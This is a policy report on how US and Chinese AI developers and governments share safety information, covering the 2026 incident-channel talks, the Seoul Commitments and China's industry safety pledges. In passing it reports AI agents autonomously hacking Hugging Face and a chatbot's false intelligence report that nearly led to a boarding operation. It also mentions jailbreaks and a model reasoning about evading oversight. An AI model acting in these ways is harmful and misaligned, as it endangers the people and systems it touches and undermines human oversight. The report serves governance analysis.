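# Chinese AI companies' safety commitments and the exchange of safety information between US and Chinese developers

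## The companies, the incidents and the official talks

Nearly all of the most capable AI models come from companies in the United States and China. A few Chinese companies signed the voluntary safety commitments announced in Seoul in May 2024, and more signed a voluntary set that Chinese industry drew up that December. The leading American companies share safety information through a body that has no Chinese member. The two governments held one official meeting on AI in May 2024, let the talks lapse, and did not agree until September 2026 to set up a line for reporting AI incidents to each other. These arrangements affect whether developers (companies that train models, as distinct from those that only use them) in one country can find out about a dangerous flaw or event that a developer in the other has learned of.

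Developers can learn about safety findings from the other country if the discoverer publishes them. But much of the most important information is awkward to publish because attackers could read it too. It can instead be shared privately in two ways. In developer-level exchange, companies tell each other directly or through a body they run, with no government as a party. In the official route, a company tells its own government, that government tells the other over an official channel, and the second government tells its own companies. All three steps must work for the official route to succeed, but the agreements that Washington and Beijing published in 2026 deal only with communication between the governments.

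### The Chinese developers and their distance from the frontier

Zhipu AI, which has used the name Z.ai since 2025, grew out of a Tsinghua University research group in 2019 and makes the GLM models. It is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, so exporting controlled goods, software and technology to it requires a licence. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company set up by a hedge fund founder in 2023, became known worldwide in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. R1 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models and releases the weights of many of them, but keeps some of its strongest models closed. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2021, makes text, speech and video models and runs a popular companion app. Moonshot AI, founded in Beijing in 2023, makes the Kimi models. *Despite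 trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Mythos, from the American developer Anthropic, as examples of the world's most powerful models, and describes China as slightly behind at the cutting edge.

How far Chinese models trail the best closed models depends on the measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a wider gap in hacking skill, with open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, lagging by six to seven months.

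The gap is smaller in user votes. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the autumn talks, cites Stanford's AI Index for a 39-point difference between the top American and top Chinese models on a site where users vote blind between two answers. The points are Elo ratings, as in chess, so a 39-point lead means that voters should prefer the American model in 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%, of pairings. (The commentary also calls this a gap of 2.7%, which means very little because an Elo scale has no natural zero.) Its conclusion that the old generational lead has basically gone is a bit strong, since it also reports that American models still held the first six places in September, though seven or eight of the top 20 were Chinese.

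With a lag of a few months, a safety warning can arrive early enough to be useful and still concern something the recipient is about to build. If an American developer finds in April that its newest model can break into well-defended networks, a model with comparable skill will, by Epoch AI's estimate, be available to download by about the end of the year.

Each country is also exposed to the other's models. Huxiu reports that Chinese models were processing 61.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a week on OpenRouter, a platform through which programmers use many companies' models. That was about three times the American total; a year earlier, American models had 76% of the traffic. OpenRouter is only one part of the market, and its users probably care a lot about price. Still, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) notes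 that American companies build on Chinese models. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China. American engineers can download Chinese open-weight models and attack them as much as they like, but Chinese engineers can't do this with closed American models and so depend much more on what American developers tell them.

### What there is to tell

"Safety information" covers several rather different things, and an arrangement that suits one may be useless for another.

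A flaw is a weakness in a model. The standard example is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its safeguards, such as a role-play prompt that gets it to explain how to culture a pathogen. A threat actor is a person or group misusing models, such as a gang that opens accounts with four companies and uses their chatbots to write ransomware. A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can do, whether or not anyone has misused it. The obvious example is Mythos, whose release in April 2026 showed unprecedented cyberattack capabilities and raised high-level concern in both countries, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

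An incident report is an account of an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Lim and Kok recount that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents acting autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. A report on that hack would describe what the agents were doing beforehand, how they got in and how long they went unnoticed. A remedy is anything that stops such an incident from happening again, such as a filter that catches a role-play prompt before it reaches the model.

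Each kind of safety information is hard to share for a different reason. A precise description of a jailbreak gives the recipient the means to use it, and a jailbreak written for one company's model often works on another's. Details of a threat actor are safe to share with an honest recipient, but if the actor works for the recipient's government, sharing them tips the actor off. A competitor can learn what is achievable from a finding about a dangerous capability. Remedies are the easiest to share, although a good engineer can often work out the vulnerability from the patch.

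The Hugging Face case also shows that a model's nationality is a poor predictor of who will need it. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards had blocked the work. The team fought off the American agents with an open model from China.

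### Geneva and the two-year gap

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science ministry, planning commission, internet regulator and industry ministry (MIIT) took part only as supporting agencies. It interprets Beijing as treating the talks as another way to stabilise the whole relationship, like the earlier climate dialogues, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

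No second round followed. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue on the subject.

Analysts offer several largely compatible explanations for why the official talks stopped. All of them cite distrust and competition, and the mismatch in Geneva probably contributed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* puts more weight on bureaucratic capacity. It argues that political will at the top achieves nothing unless each side has agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through, and that the American side loses much of its bureaucratic leadership every four years. The change of administration in January 2025 fits that account but can't explain the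 eight months before it. Those months are in some ways better evidence for the argument about agencies. Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, yet their officials did not meet again on AI.

### From Beijing to the September summit

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman gave no date, agenda or list of participants, and Chow found that few details had come out by July.

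The two sides' trade negotiating teams had become the main coordinators of AI issues, according to a Fudan University commentary that cites Reuters. The practical advantage is that these teams meet often and know each other. The drawback is that the same teams now handle both AI safety and tariffs, and the commentary predicts that the dialogue will lean towards trade questions, including export controls.

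The two sides also wanted different things from the talks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint, said that Chinese officials worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, and that both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis. Some Americans favoured the talks for another reason. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché in Beijing, argued in Chow's article that talking lets Washington see China's progress and failures, as well as its vulnerabilities, which she spoke of exploiting. This argument is quite effective for American sceptics, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say as little as possible.

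Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the Trump administration's first AI talks with China would take place before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. The run-up to the talks was tense. On 8 September, Lim and Kok report, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. China called the charge groundless. Huxiu retells an 18 September CNN report of a near miss that spring. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to process intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread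 the report and found it baseless.

Huxiu presents this episode as the direct cause of the incident channel. Its evidence is the sequence of dates (the story on the 18th, talks on the 20th, a published agreement on the 26th), and it concedes that neither government has connected them. Reports that the US planned to raise AI risks at the talks were already circulating before CNN's story. The near miss probably did at least make the case for a channel easier to grasp.

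On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent described the proposal as a line of communication and nothing like a treaty. Stanciuc also reports that Greer said the talks had left out chip export controls, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The official Chinese account of the meeting did not mention the proposal. Four days later, according to Roytburg, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI.

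That same day, 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position. A few hours later, Xi spoke beside him at the White House of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

### What the two governments wrote down

The White House published its account of the summit on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which match almost clause for clause.

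| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Standing of the talks | the two countries "established" them | the two sides agree on their "establishment" |
| Purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits | to exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
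| Channel | agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September describes an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so an SI incident is an AI incident. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" means a system far beyond human ability, and a channel reserved for incidents with such systems would go unused for some time. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. Beijing's English text continued to use "AI". The difference seems to matter little beyond diplomatic courtesy, though it is a small warning that one side's summary of a joint agreement may not bind the other.

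The omissions are more serious. Neither government defined an incident, set a threshold or time limit for reporting one, or named an office to send or receive reports. Neither passage includes Bessent's condition, stated five days earlier, that the incident should threaten national security.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the channel on 10 November, when he spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September wording did not include this exchange of testing methods, which is the only part of the plan that concerns dangerous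 capabilities before they have harmed anyone.

He also described the channel a little differently. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), it would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models, which makes disclosure a duty, or at least an option. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) points out that the published speech gave no start date and no procedure for handling alerts.

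Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding and a brief hug, with the disputes over AI chips and export controls still unresolved. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. If so, this goes well beyond the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. But Voice of America noted that month, in *US, China leaders agree on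 human control of military SI*, that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists fresh American curbs on AI chips among the possible threats to the truce.

### The state of the channel in December 2026

By early December 2026, neither government had announced that the channel was open. The only public information is an agreement to establish one and Bessent's description of what it would do.

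The two governments have also not published who would staff the line. Bessent leads the American side, which suggests the Treasury would, but no official has said so. He Lifeng's trade team has negotiated for China, and Huxiu observed in late September that Beijing had not said which body would run the line. This matters because a trade official who is told that an American AI agent is running uncontrolled in a Chinese hospital network needs to know whom to call. Of the Chinese agencies involved in the Geneva talks, MIIT or the internet regulator is the most likely to know.

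There are now three public definitions of an incident, and they classify real cases differently. The cargo-ship episode clearly qualifies under the September proposal, since it nearly led to American forces boarding a Chinese vessel. The Hugging Face hack may not, because it is unclear whose national security was at stake. Under the November description, the hack qualifies because it was serious and carried out by an American company's agents, while the ship episode qualifies only if Washington is willing to report a mistake by its own special forces. The summit texts would cover both, along with many trivial events. None of the three definitions covers a newly discovered jailbreak until somebody uses it. According to Huxiu, it remains unsettled who decides that a threat to national security is severe, and whether one side may set the threshold alone. Huxiu says that China insists on reciprocity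 so that the United States does not control the definition.

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua, is still fairly hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism does not need strategic trust first, only an admission that both sides are vulnerable. He said that named contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help to establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He seems right about what a channel needs, but the two governments have published none of these things. Earlier direct lines between Washington and Beijing also give some reason for doubt. When American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

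Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thinks the mechanism is easily achievable as a confidence-building measure but wonders whether anyone will use it. Lim and Kok also point out that the private sector is missing, which matters more for developers. The companies hold the logs and usually know about an incident first. According to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, the American side had intended before the September talks to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information. The passages on AI that the two governments published after the summit do not mention the laboratories.

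## What Zhipu AI promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul Commitments. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among them. American companies also signed, so if any promise obliges a Chinese developer to warn an American one about a dangerous flaw, it should be in this text.

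### How the commitments came about

Seoul was the second AI summit. China had signed the governments' joint declaration at the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. It did not sign the Seoul declaration but did sign the one in Paris the following year, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. Zhipu therefore signed the companies' text at a summit where its own government did not sign the declaration.

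The same study traces the companies' text to safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. In a safety framework, a developer states which severe risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches one. The Seoul Commitments ask every signatory to publish such a framework.

The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists nine American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

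The organisers wanted more Chinese companies to sign. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that they approached Chinese companies before the summit because they realised the text would be worth much less without China, the second country at the frontier. He adds that the companies that did not sign were not necessarily uninterested, but he does not name them or say how they answered. Two of his remarks about the text that Chinese industry drew up that December may help explain why a company with no particular reason to hurry would have waited. He writes that Beijing wanted to show at the time that it was not over-regulating AI, and a promise to stop at red lines could look too restrictive, and that Beijing tends to launch a Chinese version of an idea before joining the international one.

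Zhipu's reasons for not waiting are hard to establish. The only direct evidence is a statement in the press release by its chief executive, Zhang Peng, that artificial general intelligence brings a responsibility to align AI systems with human values. This is so general that almost any signatory could have written it. Zhang's later conduct is slightly better evidence. In October 2025 he signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found no other signatories among their leaders. Zhang seems to take extreme risks seriously, but Zhipu, which Singer ranks third in China's market for business customers, probably also saw the commercial value of appearing beside Google and OpenAI.

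Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025) reported that they were the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, the American chip designer NVIDIA, and Magic, a Californian start-up that works on automating programming. That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have not signed, so the Seoul text has never covered most of the best-known Chinese models.

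### The eight paragraphs

The main part of the text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". Five of them are under the first outcome, on managing risk.

Under paragraph I, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider test results from outsiders, such as the government of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Zhipu is China.

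Under Paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitors how close its models are to them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples, and take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate. Zhipu would therefore consult Chinese officials and OpenAI American ones, and nobody is responsible for checking that their thresholds match. Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher quoted in the British press release, called for interoperable thresholds, and for developers to share their experience of risk assessment so that companies and countries do not repeat the same mistakes.

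In paragraph III, the company promises to explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or securing unreleased weights. In paragraph IV, it promises to set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. It may continue to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". In paragraph V, it promises to keep investing in its ability to meet these commitments.

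The promise not to deploy is the best-known part of the text. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it as a strong pre-commitment that puts prevention ahead of commercial pressure. This is a bit generous, because the company that makes the promise also chooses the threshold, tests the model and decides whether the mitigations are good enough. It can keep the promise by setting a threshold that its models never reach. Signatories may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. The Future of Life Institute found that four signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

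For Zhipu, the promise matters most just before a release, because the company publishes the weights of its GLM models and can't withdraw them once people have downloaded them. OpenAI can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

The remaining three paragraphs are less demanding. Under paragraph VI, which makes up the whole second outcome, the company assigns roles, responsibilities and resources for carrying out the first five. The third outcome is transparency, and its first paragraph, VII, covers what the company tells outsiders. Under paragraph VIII, the company explains how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks, so a company that involves none can comply by saying so.

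The document's only deadline is for the safety framework, which each company was to publish by the French summit of February 2025. Zhipu missed it. The document provides for no monitoring body and no penalty, so enforcement depends on people reading the frameworks and complaining. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from the time, considered the commitments more real than almost any other kind, but doubted that people would do this, noting that hardly anyone checked what the existing safety frameworks said or whether companies followed them.

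### The two passages on information

The companies agree to implement eight "current best practices", listed before the numbered paragraphs. One is "to work toward information sharing". It doesn't specify what information to share, with whom or by when. It also requires only effort, so a company that sends two engineers to a workshop has arguably kept the promise.

Under paragraph VII, companies "will" be publicly transparent about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They "should" still give the more detailed information they cannot publish to "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

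The change from "will" to "should" weakens the second half, and "as appropriate" lets the company decide whether and when to share. Theclause covers only information about the company's own risk assessments, thresholds and mitigations, so a newly discovered jailbreak is included only as part of the company's assessment of its own model. The word "including" leaves the list of trusted actors open, so Zhipu could decide that OpenAI is one. But the only trusted actor the drafters identified is the home government or an appointed body, presumably one appointed by that government.

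Two papers have tried to make the paragraph more precise. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) argues that existing arrangements, both voluntary and compulsory, rarely specify what companies should report, and that reports come too late to be of much use. It proposes that companies report "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous, as soon as their tests reveal them. For example, before a model can scheme against its developers, it must be able to reason that oversight exists and might be worth evading. Companies would report to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to study and test advanced models. The institutes would share the information with each other where the recipient could keep it secure. The paper counts China among the countries with such a body, so the scheme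 could include Zhipu.

In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) applies the paragraph to the period before a model exists. He suggests that a company announce, publicly or to trusted actors only, when training will start, how much computing power it will use and how capable it expects the model to be. The company might say publicly that its security is adequate but give the details only to its home government. Belfield also mentions a legal reason to prefer governments as recipients. Sharing commercial secrets with a government or the public should not raise competition-law concerns, but sharing them with a select group of competitors might.

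Both proposals would make paragraph VII far more useful, but neither creates a direct channel between developers in different countries. Under Pistillo and Stix's scheme, a warning from Zhipu would reach OpenAI through a Chinese institute and an American one, so it would still take the official route, though with specialists handling it instead of trade negotiators.

### The fuller wording of 2023

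The eight best practices in the Seoul text follow the eight headings of a more detailed document, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, in the same order and often word for word. The Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to sign that document in 2023. Under its second heading, companies agree to work toward information sharing "among companies and governments", and a list of subjects to cover follows.

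| | White House, 2023 | Seoul list of best practices | Seoul paragraph VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | companies and governments | none named | the public; for details, "trusted actors", including home governments |
| Subjects | trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, attempts to circumvent safeguards | none named | how the company carries out paragraphs I to VI |
| Means | establish or join a forum | none named | none named |
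| Deadline | none | none | none |

The Seoul drafters shortened other headings too. They dropped the mention of watermarks from the heading on labelling AI-generated content and the mention of bias from the one on societal research. Those cuts removed examples without changing the promise, but the cut to the heading on information sharing removed who was to receive the information and what it was to be about. No public record explains why. The drafters may just have been tidying the text, or they may have foreseen that it would be harder to get both Zhipu and the leading American laboratories to agree if the text named "companies" as recipients.

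Pistillo and Stix count nine Seoul signatories that had also signed the White House text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed both, so they have promised to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with companies and governments, and the wording doesn't limit this to American companies and governments. Zhipu has made only the shorter promise in the Seoul text.

Even the longer one is fairly weak. It firmly commits companies only to establishing or joining a forum that develops shared standards, and this forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about threats. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments, including this one, into 30 yes-or-no questions. It scores 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024, including Apple, which signed that year.

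All 16 companies had joined a forum, since all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably passed on information about risks, and for most of them this was the Frontier Model Forum, the leading American developers' own body. Nine had shared information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shared non-public information with a government, through agreements that let the institute test their models.

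A company that shared information secretly would have scored zero, so the true figures may be higher. Still, every company met the clearest and easiest demand. Wang and colleagues could at least tell who had done what, because the White House text named recipients and a mechanism. The Seoul phrase would give a scorer no basis for judging whether a company had complied. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilment.

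### A flaw in two countries' models

Suppose Zhipu's testers are preparing a new GLM model for release. They find that a certain way of wording requests makes it write working attacks on the control software of a water-treatment plant. They suspect other companies' models have the same weakness. They can't access the closed American models, so they download gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, run it on their own machines, and find that the same wording works on it.

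The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced in existence, so a developer a few months behind could argue that they don't apply to it. The September 2023 version of the White House commitments avoids this problem by covering any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. Zhipu would now find it awkward to argue that it is behind, because in August 2026 it said that its GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

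If the new model counts as frontier, Zhipu must include the flaw in that model's risk assessment, because the flaw shows that a safeguard does not work. It must then compare the result with its threshold for cyberattacks. If the risk is above the threshold, Zhipu must fix the problem or hold back the release. If it is below, Zhipu can publish the weights with the flaw still in them without breaking a promise. Zhipu has no such duties for gpt-oss, because signatories undertake to assess the risks of their own models.

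Zhipu must also be open about how it handled the matter, but it need not publish the wording of the trick, since that would increase risk. A sentence saying that its testers had found and fixed a weakness would probably be enough. Under paragraph VII, Zhipu "should" share the details with a trusted actor, most obviously the Chinese government.

By its own account, Zhipu also puts the government first. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it reported a written policy of promptly telling a regulator when tests show that a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk. It did not choose the option that added a public statement. It also reported having 24-hour contacts at government agencies for particular kinds of risk. OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, so Zhipu's policy is stricter on paper. Zhipu's answers call for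 some caution, because it also said in the survey that it had published its safety framework, which the institute's 2026 index contradicts. According to that index, though, a 2023 Chinese regulation also requires providers of generative AI to report unlawful content and misuse by users to the authorities, although the rule was aimed more at harmful content than at attacks on waterworks.

OpenAI is the last to find out, if it finds out at all. Telling OpenAI would be a good way for Zhipu to "work toward information sharing", but nothing Zhipu promised in Seoul requires it.

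The most practical way to share the jailbreak relies on another of the eight best practices, in which the receiving company promises to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it pays rewards for reported bugs and welcomes responsible disclosures from third parties. The Seoul text would allow an engineer at Zhipu to send OpenAI the jailbreak like any other outsider. This would take a few minutes and need no agreement between the companies, but somebody at Zhipu would have to want to do it, and the law in both countries would have to allow it.

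The result would be much the same if OpenAI found the flaw first. Its home government is in Washington, and Zhipu would depend on what OpenAI or the two governments chose to share.

A developer can also publicly warn about another company's model, as Anthropic did in October 2026. Digitimes (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that GLM-5.3 came close to one of Anthropic's Mythos models at developing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system, but lacked sufficient safety protections. Anthropic could say this at little risk because anyone can download GLM-5.3 and find out how weak its safeguards are.

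## What the Chinese industry commitments promise

On 24 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments written in China. They included DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed the Seoul Commitments. For most of China's best-known models, then, any duty to share safety information would have to appear in these Chinese commitments.

### An industry pledge with a ministry behind it

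The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) launched the commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the alliance to a 2017 request from several ministries. Its members include private companies, state-owned enterprises, universities and government bodies. In practice, it is run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry (MIIT). A company that signs is therefore making a promise to its own trade body and, indirectly, to a ministry.

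No law enforces the promise. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, nonetheless considers CAICT's follow-up a sign of serious intent in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). CAICT asked the signatories to send it details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to evaluate safety. It wanted to compile good practice for the whole industry, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as references.

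In return, CAICT tests companies' models and issues certificates. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), the alliance helps recruit companies to take part. The Carnegie Endowment found that such certificates don't provide full legal protection, but they give companies hints about where regulation is going and help them sell to government buyers.

An earlier pledge from the alliance did precede regulation. In early 2019 the internet regulator told the AIIA to set up a CAICT-led committee on AI and online content. The committee drafted a "self-discipline pledge" on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what a news or video app shows next. Companies promised to protect users' data, respect their right to choose, and spread a healthy online culture. By 2020 the committee had also created a certificate based on its draft technical requirements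 for news recommendation. The regulator published a draft regulation on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and the final version that December. A regulation covering deepfakes, which the committee had also studied, followed in November 2022.

Singer concludes that the alliance's work became the foundation of these regulations. The Carnegie Endowment more cautiously describes the committee as a preview of the rules and a chance for the regulator to learn about the technology, and notes that most of the drafting took place in private. Carnegie's account seems better supported. The regulator commissioned the committee, so the pledge and the regulations may both have followed from what the regulator already wanted. The regulator also issued two cruder rules on the same subjects in late 2019, while the committee was still at work.

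The 2024 commitments came from MIIT's side of the government, and neither Singer nor Concordia AI mentions a request from the internet regulator. So the precedent is suggestive, but I would not be surprised if these commitments remained voluntary.

Turning such a commitment into law might not help American developers much. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a Chinese professor of AI governance, said that China's regulation of frontier AI relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

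### The companies that signed

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the signatories under their registered names, some of which are hard to recognise. (The English copy calls DeepSeek "DeepQuest".) Under their usual names, they are:

- the model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI;
- the technology groups Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Ant Group, and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine;
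- the older AI specialists iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm;
- the security company 360;
- China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both the Chinese commitments and the Seoul commitments. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments first, while MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Chinese ones first and joined the Seoul list about six weeks later. At the end of January 2025, Singer wrote that the Chinese commitments might lead more companies to sign the Seoul ones, and these two did so ten days after his article appeared. The other 14 companies that signed the Chinese commitments have not signed the Seoul ones.

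By July 2025 five more companies had signed the Chinese commitments, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is a leading developer of general-purpose models. They brought the total to 22 signatories, though the International AI Safety Report of 2026, as China Daily describes it, still refers to 17.

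Moonshot is on neither list and did not sign in Seoul, so it has made neither set of promises. It has still done some safety work, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, which reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had limited Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### The six commitments

Under Commitment I, a company names a leader responsible for AI safety, sets up a specialist team and manages risk throughout model development and deployment. It sets "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes appropriate safety measures when it releases a model openly.

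Under Commitment II, signatories promise to have experts red-team their models, or attack them to find weaknesses, before each release or update. For large models, the tests prioritize general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, as well as performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These are mostly areas where customers would use a model, so the tests seem aimed more at preventing bad advice to a hospital than at preventing help with making a pathogen. The commitment doesn't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks.

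In Commitment III, companies promise to guard against data poisoning, in which an attacker slips corrupted examples into the training data, and to encrypt and restrict access to the data that customers upload. Commitment IV covers the hardware and software on which the models run. Companies promise to monitor these systems, regularly test them by trying to break in, and prepare emergency procedures for successful attacks. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which helps explain why so much of the text is about ordinary computer security.

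Commitment V covers transparency, and Commitment VI covers research into newer applications, such as agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and robots. Companies promise to study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in these systems and publish their findings.

The table compares these promises with the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it.

| | Seoul Commitments | December 2024 Commitments |
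|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | levels at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, with an explanation | "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Promise to stop | no development or deployment if the company cannot keep the risk below its threshold | none |
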